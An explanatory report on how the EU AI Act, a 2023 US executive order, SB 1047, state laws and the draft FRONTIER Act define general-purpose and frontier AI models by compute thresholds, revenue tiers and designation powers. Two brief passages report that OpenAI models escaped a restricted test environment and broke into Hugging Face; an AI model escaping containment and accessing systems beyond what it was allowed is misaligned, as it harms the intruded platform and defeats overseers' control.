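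## General-purpose AI models in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model by the range of things it can do. Like the developmental potential that Australian law uses to define some embryos, this is hard to test, so regulators rely heavily on two training-compute thresholds. A model above 10^23 FLOP usually counts as general-purpose if it can produce language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that a general-purpose model belongs to a smaller class with "systemic risk".

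The duties fall on the provider, normally the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

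### How general-purpose models entered the law

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no category for general-purpose models. It defined an AI system as software developed with at least one listed technique and able to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The list included machine learning, logic-based approaches, and statistical and optimisation methods, so the definition arguably covered a good deal of ordinary statistical software. The proposal would have let the Commission update the list through delegated acts.

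Most duties in the proposal depended on a system's intended purpose. Software for sorting job applications was high-risk, for example, while a spam filter was not. This approach works poorly for a language model that its developer sells to a recruiter, a hospital and a games studio. The developer could truthfully say that it intended none of those uses in particular. Most of the duties would then have fallen to the recruiter, who cannot inspect the training data.

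EU member governments were already working on rules for general-purpose AI when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later the Council agreed its position, which added a definition of "general purpose AI system". The term covered any system that its provider intended to perform generally applicable functions, such as translation, speech recognition or answering questions. The Council left the detailed requirements to a later Commission act.

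ChatGPT made the problem much more urgent, because millions of people were soon using one product to write code, draft letters and do homework. In June 2023 Parliament added a second category, the "foundation model", with duties that fell directly on its developer. It also defined "general purpose AI system" by a test nearly opposite to the Council's. The Council's test depended on what the provider intended, whereas Parliament's was whether people could use the system in many applications that nobody had specifically designed it for.

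In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Negotiators reached a compromise that December, with light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) describes the chapter on these models as one of the changes the Council and Parliament made to the proposal. The final Act, published in July 2024, also dropped the proposal's list of techniques. It defines an AI system mainly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs.

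### Significant generality

Article 3(63), which Open Future (2025) quotes in full, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that has "significant generality," can competently do "a wide range of distinct tasks," and can be built into a variety of products by other developers. The definition applies however the provider releases the model, so it covers models that anyone can download as well as those behind a paid service.

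The Article mentions training by "self-supervision", in which a model learns by predicting missing parts of its data, such as the next word. But the words "including where" introduce this only as an example, so a model trained by some future method can still qualify.

This functional wording should age well, but it is vague. The Article does not specify how many tasks a model must perform, how competently it must perform them, or when two tasks are distinct. Translating from French and translating from German could count as one task or two. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that "significant generality" remained undefined even after the Commission issued its guidelines. The Act's preamble helps a little by suggesting that models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale self-supervised training should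 count as general.

The definition leaves out models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release. This spares researchers paperwork for every experiment, but it also creates a gap for incidents during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that enforcement in this case was unclear because the Act generally exempts testing before release.

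The Commission has narrowed the gap by treating some internal use as placing a model on the market. According to its FAQ, this applies when the use is essential to providing a product or service to others, or when it affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that is only testing an unreleased model can still argue that it meets neither condition.

### High-impact capabilities and the 10^25 presumption

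Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

This makes the legal test relative to the best models at the time. Suppose the best models score 80 on a benchmark and a new model also scores 80, so it has high-impact capabilities. A year later the best models score 95. The older model no longer matches them, although it can still do everything it could do before, including helping someone attack a power grid if it could do that when it was new.

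A relative test makes sense if the main worry is that nobody yet understands the newest models, but it is much less suitable for a fixed danger. The Article also does not specify how many models count as "most advanced" or which capabilities to compare, so it is unclear how to classify a model that matches the best at writing code but is far behind in biology.

The compute threshold is clearer for providers. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP (ai-act-law.eu). Because the measure is cumulative, a developer cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the training into stages. According to DLA Piper, the guidelines also require the developer of a distilled model, which learns by imitating a larger one, to include the larger model's compute in the total.

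*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute as sufficient but not necessary for classifying a model as systemically risky. The threshold is indeed not necessary, because a model below it can qualify through its capabilities or a Commission decision. But "sufficient" is slightly too strong, because the provider of a model above the threshold can rebut the presumption that the model poses systemic risk.

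### Rebutting the presumption

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. Developers plan compute in advance, so they will often learn this before training ends.

With the notification, the provider may argue that "exceptionally" the model does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof and could, for instance, submit test results showing that the model is well behind the most advanced ones. The extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold and end only when the Commission informs the provider that it has accepted the argument, so a provider that stops complying while it waits is taking a risk.

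Article 52 is less clear about models that newer ones have overtaken. It lets a provider contest the classification when notifying the Commission, but its procedure for later reassessment covers only models that the Commission has designated individually. A provider whose model was among the best in 2024 and is unremarkable now has no obvious way to get it out of the class. Raising the threshold would remove many such models at once.

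### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which the Springlex's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* page sets out. They are:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
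- training compute, or related measures such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users.

The preamble, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, calls for an overall assessment, so no single criterion is decisive. The last two criteria concern how widely people use a model rather than what it can do. A model need only have capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so the Commission could in principle designate a model with only moderate capabilities if half of Europe's businesses relied on it.

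The main weakness of a compute threshold is that a developer may find a way to make a very capable model with less compute. Designation guards against this, but the Commission has to notice the model first and then defend its judgment. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal.

### The Commission's 10^23 guideline

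The Act gives a number for systemic risk but none for general-purpose models, so thousands of developers could not easily tell whether the basic duties applied to them. In July 2025, two weeks before those duties took effect, the Commission published the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). They treat a model as general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

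- its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP
- it can generate language (as text or audio), images from text, or video from text.

An earlier draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP and called it a presumption. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes the change to a higher threshold that is only "indicative".

The Commission chose these outputs because they are flexible. Language matters most because a model that generates it can usually perform a wider range of tasks, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) explains. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes a model that only transcribes speech, which produces text and may exceed 10^23 FLOP but whose tasks are too narrow for it to count as general-purpose. A model below that threshold can still count if it is general enough. A model that designs proteins seems to fall outside the guideline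 however much compute its developer uses, although its risks could be serious.

The Commission says that 10^23 FLOP is typical for training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset, which links the figure to the Act's preamble. By the usual formula, training such a model takes 6 billion operations per token, so it reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens (10^23 ÷ 6 billion), more than Meta used for Llama 3-70B. A billion-parameter model trained on fewer tokens may therefore be general in the preamble's sense and still fall below the guideline's threshold.

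The guidelines' own examples, which PPC Land reports, show that compute and size can point in different directions. Together with the two Meta models discussed earlier, they give these results:

| Language model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's Model A | 3.8 billion | 7.5 × 10^22 | No | No |
| Commission's Model H | 1 billion | 6.5 × 10^23 | Yes | No |
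| Llama 3-70B | 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |

Llama 3-70B was trained with 63 times the compute in the guideline and it generates text, so it is a general-purpose model. Its training compute was 63% of the systemic-risk threshold, so the law does not presume that it has high-impact capabilities. A model with the same 70 billion parameters would have crossed that threshold if Meta had trained it on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

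The cluster of 8,960 Google chips in the earlier estimate would reach the 10^23 FLOP threshold in about 17 hours and the 10^25 FLOP threshold in about 70 days.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that ignores the 10^23 FLOP threshold will probably have to explain why.

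### The one-third rule for modified models

Many companies fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further on their own data. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. Even then, it has to document only its changes. Without these limits, a hospital that adapted Llama to summarise medical notes might have to write the same documents as Meta.

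One-third of Llama 3-70B's training compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that. A company that used 3 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the model would become a provider, and one that used more than 3.7 × 10^24 would bring the cumulative total above 10^25.

Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports fallback thresholds for companies that modify a model without knowing the original model's training compute. The threshold is one-third of 10^25 FLOP if the original has systemic risk, and one-third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not. The second threshold is so low that a company that knew the training compute of Llama 3-70B could use about 60 times as much compute to modify it before becoming a provider as a company that could not estimate it.

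Because the limit is a fraction of the original model's training compute, it allows very large modifications to the largest models. If the original model took 10^26 FLOP, another company could use 3 × 10^25 to modify it without becoming a provider, which is three times the compute at which the law presumes systemic risk in a model trained from scratch. The rule is a reasonable measure of which company did most of the training, but a poor measure of how much more dangerous the modification made the model. The draft also applied the rule to a developer's later versions of its own model, but Orrick notes that the final text limits it to other companies.

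### The power to change the threshold

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the 10^25 threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can also add benchmarks and indicators, and Article 52 lets it update the criteria in Annex XIII, but these powers probably would not let it abandon compute altogether. Parliament or the Council can veto a change within three months, or six if either asks for an extension. Parliament twice used a similar veto against the Commission's definition of nanomaterials in food.

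The Article mentions algorithmic improvements and better hardware as reasons to change the threshold, but these don't determine whether it should go up or down. Suppose the best model of 2023 took 10^25 FLOP to train, the best model today takes 10^27, and better algorithms now let developers match the 2023 model with only 10^24. A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models should rise towards 10^27, while one meant to cover every model as capable as the best of 2023 should fall to 10^24.

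The relative wording of Article 3(64) supports raising the threshold, as does the case for concentrating on a few companies. The people drafting the safety chapter of the code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. If dozens of models cross the threshold, many will not be among the most advanced, and rebuttals that the Act describes as exceptional could become routine. The AI safety unit of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, had only about 40 people, according to the *New York Times* report.

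The argument against raising the threshold is that a model does not become safer because a competitor releases a better one. American officials repeatedly raised their export limits for computers to keep pace with the market, until the limits no longer separated militarily useful machines from the rest. The Commission could repeat that mistake if it considers only how many models exceed the threshold. The strongest case for a higher threshold would include evidence that the newly exempt models are safe enough without the duties.

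Governments have pressed for a change to the threshold since at least 2025. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although dozens of models were about to cross the threshold.

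The legislature could also have changed the rules that summer, when it amended the AI Act to deal with problems such as missing technical standards. The votes took place on 16 and 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The amendments postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems but did not change the classification procedure in Article 52. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* still gave the threshold as 10^25 in late August, and by early December there was no sign of a delegated act changing it.

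### Enforcement up to December 2026

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaking them until a year later. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3-70B, have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. These requests concern how companies manage risk and do not seem to have led to a dispute about which models the definition covers.

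Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. The Commission does not seem to have published one by early December 2026, and no designation of a model has been confirmed. Rebuttals are harder to trace, because the Article does not require the Commission to publish its decisions on them. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on the definitions, which is unsurprising after four months of enforcement.

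Without a list, outsiders largely rely on what companies disclose. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They call on the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including the compute figures.

### Definitions in twenty jurisdictions

Governments elsewhere have adopted the idea of general-purpose AI much more readily than the EU's way of defining it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. It leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. Seventeen of the twenty had at least one definition of general-purpose AI or a recognised part of it, such as generative AI.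 Peru, South Africa and Switzerland had none.

Fifteen of the seventeen jurisdictions define models by a written description, the type of content a model produces, or both. Only the EU and South Korea add a capability trigger, such as a compute threshold, and let officials designate a model. South Korea also considers how people use the model.

Most of the 52 definitions in the survey do not mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks, which is the central idea of Article 3(63). Eighteen define generative AI simply by what it produces. A tool that generates only company logos could meet such a definition, but the EU would probably consider it too narrow to be general-purpose.

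Many definitions also leave unclear who has to comply. Eight definitions refer only to "AI" or "technology". The EU separates a model from an AI system, which is the finished product built around it, such as a chatbot with its interface and filters. The developer of a model has duties for it, but a bank that offers the chatbot to customers can have duties for the system. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that separates the two in binding law.

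The EU's definitions were the only ones to include all six features that the survey looked for, such as large scale and use as a foundation for other systems. This is partly because the researchers, as they acknowledge, drew on the AI Act when they chose the features. The survey also found that only 5 of the 20 binding instruments define general-purpose AI or anything similar, compared with nearly half of the non-binding ones, and this finding does not depend on the choice of features.

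The survey describes this as a mismatch, with the most careful definitions in the documents that matter least. That seems too harsh on some of the binding laws. A Brazilian electoral rule restricts people who distribute synthetic campaign material, so it does not need to define the model that made the material. A legislature needs to define the model when it wants to regulate the developer before anyone knows how people will use the product. The survey found that so far only the EU and South Korea have binding, economy-wide laws that require providers to assess systemic risks.

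## Frontier models in United States law

Like the EU, American lawmakers rely on training compute, but they usually set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. The American figure comes from a 2023 executive order, issued when no released model had reached it. Lawmakers have since reused it, with different conditions each time, in a vetoed bill, three state laws and a bill before Congress.

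### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to report to the government on their work on "dual-use foundation models". Its main definition was functional, covering models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to perform that well. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that met the definition still counted if its developer added safeguards, which makes sense because users sometimes get around them.

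Before training a model, a company could not tell from this wording whether it would have to report. The order therefore set provisional thresholds of 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. These were to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives unfamiliarity as one reason for the higher figure of 10^26 operations. The most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 or fewer, so nobody knew what a model at 10^26 could do. A figure chosen for that reason goes out of date quickly, because developers build several such models and people learn what they can do. The paper discusses defining "frontier" by unfamiliarity instead, so that models would leave the category once regulators understood them. But somebody would have to decide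 when that had happened, and American lawmakers have kept using compute.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished writing its own conditions. By then, California's legislature had copied the order's number.

### SB 1047's two versions

SB 1047, a California bill, would have required developers to take safety precautions with "covered models". The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

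The alternative test widened the class, and would have widened it further every year. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance each year, a developer could match the 2024 standard with 5 × 10^25 operations in 2025, 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026 and 1.25 × 10^25 in 2027, and the bill would have covered all three models. The standard stayed fixed at 2024, whereas the EU's test of matching the most advanced models gets harder to meet as those models improve.

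The test's weakness was that its standard was hypothetical. No released model had used 10^26 operations when the Senate voted, so developers would have had to estimate the performance of such a model from smaller ones, and two honest developers could have reached different answers.

Opponents argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version dropped the capability test. A model now had to exceed 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million to train, at average market prices for cloud computing. The cost floor changed nothing at first, because that much compute already cost more than $100 million. But compute gets cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost $120 million at the start and the price halved every two years, the floor would gradually take over from the compute threshold:

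| Years later | Cost of 10^26 operations | Compute needed to meet both tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $120 million | 10^26 |
| 2 | $60 million | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 4 | $30 million | 3.3 × 10^26 |

The May version was meant to cover capable models that need little compute, and the final version was meant to exclude cheap models that need a lot. The legislature could have done both, but it chose to protect developers with small budgets and accepted the risk that the definition would miss efficient models.

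The final version also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. This threshold is close to the European Commission's one-third rule if the original model was trained with 10^26 operations. If the original was trained with 10^27, the Commission would let another company use up to about 3.3 × 10^26 operations to modify it before treating that company as a provider, while California's limit would have stayed at 3 × 10^25.

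From 2027, the final bill would have let a state agency replace both compute thresholds. The cost floors would have been adjusted for inflation, but any other change to them would have required a new statute. In *Scoping and Definitions Comments*, sent to an expert group advising California, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) wrote that the bill had no updating mechanism except an adjustment for inflation, but this is true only of the cost floors.

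Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. One objection in his veto message was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The legislature had narrowed the definition over the summer to answer critics who thought it too broad.

### The state laws in California, New York and Illinois

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than that, including compute the developer uses for later fine-tuning. The law has no capability test, no minimum cost and no lower threshold for biological models.

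SB 53 instead divides developers by size. Any company that trains a frontier model has some basic duties. A "large frontier developer", with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, has heavier ones, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Most of the duties concern disclosure, which may be why Newsom accepted a threshold so similar to the one he had vetoed. Including some harmless models in the definition does less damage when their developers mainly have to publish documents.

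New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a $100 million compute-cost threshold, much like SB 1047's. An amendment in March 2026 brought its definitions close to California's. Illinois followed with SB 315. By October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reported that all three states had enacted frontier AI laws.

California, New York and Illinois share a definition but impose different duties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Illinois also requires large developers to undergo independent audits. The shared definition lets companies work out their status once instead of three times, but if the 10^26 threshold is wrong, the error would affect all three states.

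The successive definitions would treat some invented models as follows, taking only the executive order's provisional thresholds and SB 1047's final wording as it would have stood before 2027:

| Model | Executive order | SB 1047, May 2024 | SB 1047, final | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, 2 × 10^26 operations, $150 million | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| General model, 2 × 10^26 operations, $60 million | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
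| General model, 5 × 10^25 operations, matching the 2024 standard | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| DNA model, 2 × 10^23 operations | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

### The FRONTIER Act's definition

Congress has not yet passed an equivalent law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. On 23 July they introduced a revised version of its main provisions on frontier models as the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925).

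The bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and applies it to foundation models, which it defines as models trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many tasks. This definition doesn't include danger, which the bill covers separately by defining "catastrophic risk" as a material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Developers have to look for that risk in every model above the threshold.

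The compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the bill covers the model, which it would not do if it counted only the original training run.

The wording is less clear when one company modifies another's model. Suppose a hospital downloads an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with very little additional compute. The combined total is above the threshold, and unlike SB 1047 and the Commission's guidelines, the definition sets no minimum for the hospital's share. The hospital could argue that it adapted a frontier model rather than "trained" one. It would probably win, but a sentence in the bill could settle the question in advance.

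### Revenue and spending tiers

The June draft and the state laws sort developers by revenue alone, and the FRONTIER Act adds spending on AI development. Each higher tier also has the duties of the tiers below it. Every developer in the table has trained a frontier model or begun to:

| Tier | State laws | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | More than $50 million in revenue | No minimum |
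| Large | More than $500 million in revenue | More than $500 million in revenue | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
| Very large | No such tier | No such tier | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |

The state laws and the June draft use revenue from the previous calendar year, while the FRONTIER Act uses revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a risk framework and pay for an annual audit. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to continually assess whether their precautions were adequate.

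The spending test changes which companies count as large. A start-up that earned $60 million and spent $3 billion on AI over three years is large under the FRONTIER Act but not under the state laws. The reverse is true of a conglomerate with $100 billion in revenue that spent $500 million on AI. The spending test seems an improvement, since AI spending has more to do with a company's ability to build a dangerous model than sales of unrelated products do.

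But the bill requires both revenue and spending. A laboratory could raise $12 billion from investors, spend it all on AI, sell nothing and stay in the lowest tier, even if it were building the most powerful model in the world for its own use. If the revenue test is meant to protect companies that can't afford compliance, it seems to add little for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

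### A threshold that officials may only raise

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who "may by regulation increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. The bill includes no power to lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons.

This fits poorly with the bill's own criteria. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level best calculated to include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, considering factors such as advances in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a model needs 1.5 × 10^26 operations today to give serious help to someone building a biological weapon, and better algorithms cut this to 5 × 10^25 by 2029. The threshold should then fall under the bill's criteria, but the Under Secretary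 could only leave it at 10^26 and announce that no increase was warranted.

The sponsors' announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), does not explain the limit but suggests a motive. In it, Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, says the bill concerns only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and spares start-ups. If the threshold can't fall, a company below it can plan on staying outside the law unless it trains a bigger model or Congress acts.

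Arnold and Bernardo describe a related worry, that an agency with broad discretion might extend a law about extreme risks to ordinary chatbots. They recommend other limits on officials, such as a clause stating the law's purpose, fixed criteria and regular reviews. The FRONTIER Act already has criteria and regular reviews, so the ban on lowering adds less protection than it would in a bill without them.

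Experience with export controls may also have made it seem sufficient to allow officials only to raise the threshold. As computers got faster, officials repeatedly raised the limit on their speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and had little reason to lower it. But developers keep learning to get more out of the same amount of training compute, so a threshold based on training compute may need to be lowered.

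There are also good reasons to raise a threshold. Arnold and Bernardo expect regulators to become confident that some large models present few risks, and to want to remove obligations from them. They also expect better algorithms and distillation to make some models below the threshold worth regulating. Both could happen at once, but the bill lets officials correct only the over-inclusion.

Two other provisions of the bill would make it more important not to set the threshold too high. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, but not on an equally dangerous model below 10^26 operations. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic frontier risks. Federal law might therefore override a state statute that tried to cover models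 below the threshold.

British ministers, by contrast, can widen the legal definition of an embryo but not narrow it, because Parliament was more worried about leaving an embryo unregulated. The FRONTIER Act seems to reflect more concern about regulating a harmless company. That choice is legitimate but odd for a bill about catastrophes. Congress could let the Under Secretary lower the compute threshold after reporting the evidence and waiting several months, much as it made presidents report and wait before relaxing computer export controls in the 1990s.

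The limit might make little difference to the biggest companies, whose new models are likely to exceed 10^26 operations anyway. It would matter more for companies that reach the same capabilities a year or two later with much less compute.

### The bill's status in December 2026

The bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September. In August, Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wanted a committee to amend the bill and vote on it in September. He also wanted to add language on containing models, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

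The bill has supporters among AI safety groups. In the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", but expects passing such a law to be a "pretty heavy lift". Its effect on state laws is a particular obstacle. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that more than 200 state legislators from both parties wrote to Congress in June demanding that the sponsors remove the part of the earlier draft that affected state laws.

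The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, reports that Democrats are set to control both chambers after that. Axios had predicted that if they won the House, they would probably work from their own AI framework instead of the bipartisan bill. Any successor bill may therefore have a different definition or a different rule about who can change it.

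### Who can change each definition

American lawmakers have divided this power in several ways:

| Text | Who acts | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Commerce Department | All the technical conditions |
| SB 1047, final | State agency, from 2027 | The compute thresholds, but not the cost floors |
| SB 53 | State technology department recommends, legislature decides | Any part of the definitions |
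| June 2026 draft | Federal AI standards centre recommends, Congress decides | Any part of the key definitions |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce | The thresholds, upwards only |

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to reassess the law's definitions every year and report to the legislature, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers could tell in advance that a new definition would cover them and whether outsiders could verify this. It can recommend a lower compute threshold, a capability test or dropping compute thresholds. The definitions change only if the legislature passes a bill, so a good recommendation could go unused for years.

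The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold without waiting for Congress, but not replace it with another measure if compute stopped being a useful proxy. California's arrangement is better for detecting that a definition has failed, but the federal one would make it quicker to raise the threshold.

Even that correction would take time. Federal agencies normally have to consult the public first, through notice and comment, and the final rule usually takes effect 30 to 60 days after publication. A White House office also reviews the most economically significant rules, which typically adds several months. The FRONTIER Act would lengthen the wait after publication to at least 180 days. If the earlier steps took a year, developers would have about 18 months between the proposal and the new threshold. When the threshold is going up, this delay is only a minor hardship,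 because the old duties last a little longer.

An agency can skip some of these steps for "good cause", as the Bureau of Industry and Security did when it waived the 30-day wait for its October 2023 rule on AI chips. Congress can also shorten the procedure in the statute.

### The electric motor case applied to AI

An agency also needs legal authority for the definition it writes. In the "small electric motor" case, the statute required the Department of Energy to set testing requirements and efficiency standards for the motors, but did not expressly direct it to define them. Under *Chevron*, judges treated that silence as permission for the department to write the definition. Since *Loper Bright*, a court that found the statute had not delegated that power would give weight to the department's 3-horsepower limit only to the extent that it found the department's reasoning persuasive.

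Suppose Congress had enacted the May 2024 version of SB 1047 without authorizing any agency to set the numbers. In 2028 an agency announces that 4 × 10^25 operations are enough to match the 2024 standard. A company with a model at 5 × 10^25 sues, and its experts put the correct figure at 7 × 10^25. Under *Chevron* the agency would probably have won if its figure was reasonable. Today the judge could decide which figure better fits the words "reasonably be expected", after hearing experts on benchmarks and algorithmic progress.

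Justice Elena Kagan warned in dissent that *Loper Bright* would give courts "a commanding role" in questions such as how to regulate AI. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* argues that this is somewhat overstated, because Congress can still delegate a definition if it does so clearly. The FRONTIER Act would expressly permit an increase to 2 × 10^26, but a reduction to 5 × 10^25 would have failed even under *Chevron*, because the word "increase" is not ambiguous.

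The bill's published text contains a drafting error. The provision that grants the power to raise the thresholds refers to lettered subsections of the definitions, but they are numbered. A court would probably read "(l)" as the twelfth definition, "frontier model", but there is no reason to leave the point to a court.

An agency with express authority to define a term must still justify its definition. The court that vacated the SECURE rule on engineered plants accepted that the agency could choose among definitions, but found that it had not explained its choice.

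### Major questions and nondelegation

The major questions doctrine also limits how much Congress can leave to an agency. Under this doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political significance. Suppose a statute lets an agency set and update the "technical conditions" for frontier models, and the agency uses a compute threshold for ten years. Then developers invent a kind of AI that needs very little compute, and the agency adds a capability test to cover it. Those developers could argue that Congress never clearly authorised such a large extension, even though "technical conditions" seems broad enough to include a capability test.

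A power to change only one number is safe in court but may be useless after a technical breakthrough, while a broader power could deal with the breakthrough but invites a lawsuit. Congress could ease this problem by naming likely changes in the statute, for example by expressly permitting a capability test if compute stops being a good measure of risk.

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand over its legislative power, but it can delegate rulemaking if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued for a stricter test, under which Congress would make the policy decisions and agencies would fill in the details. The Court kept the existing test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), when it upheld a telecommunications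 subsidy programme. The FRONTIER Act's instruction to include the models that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest would very probably satisfy that test.

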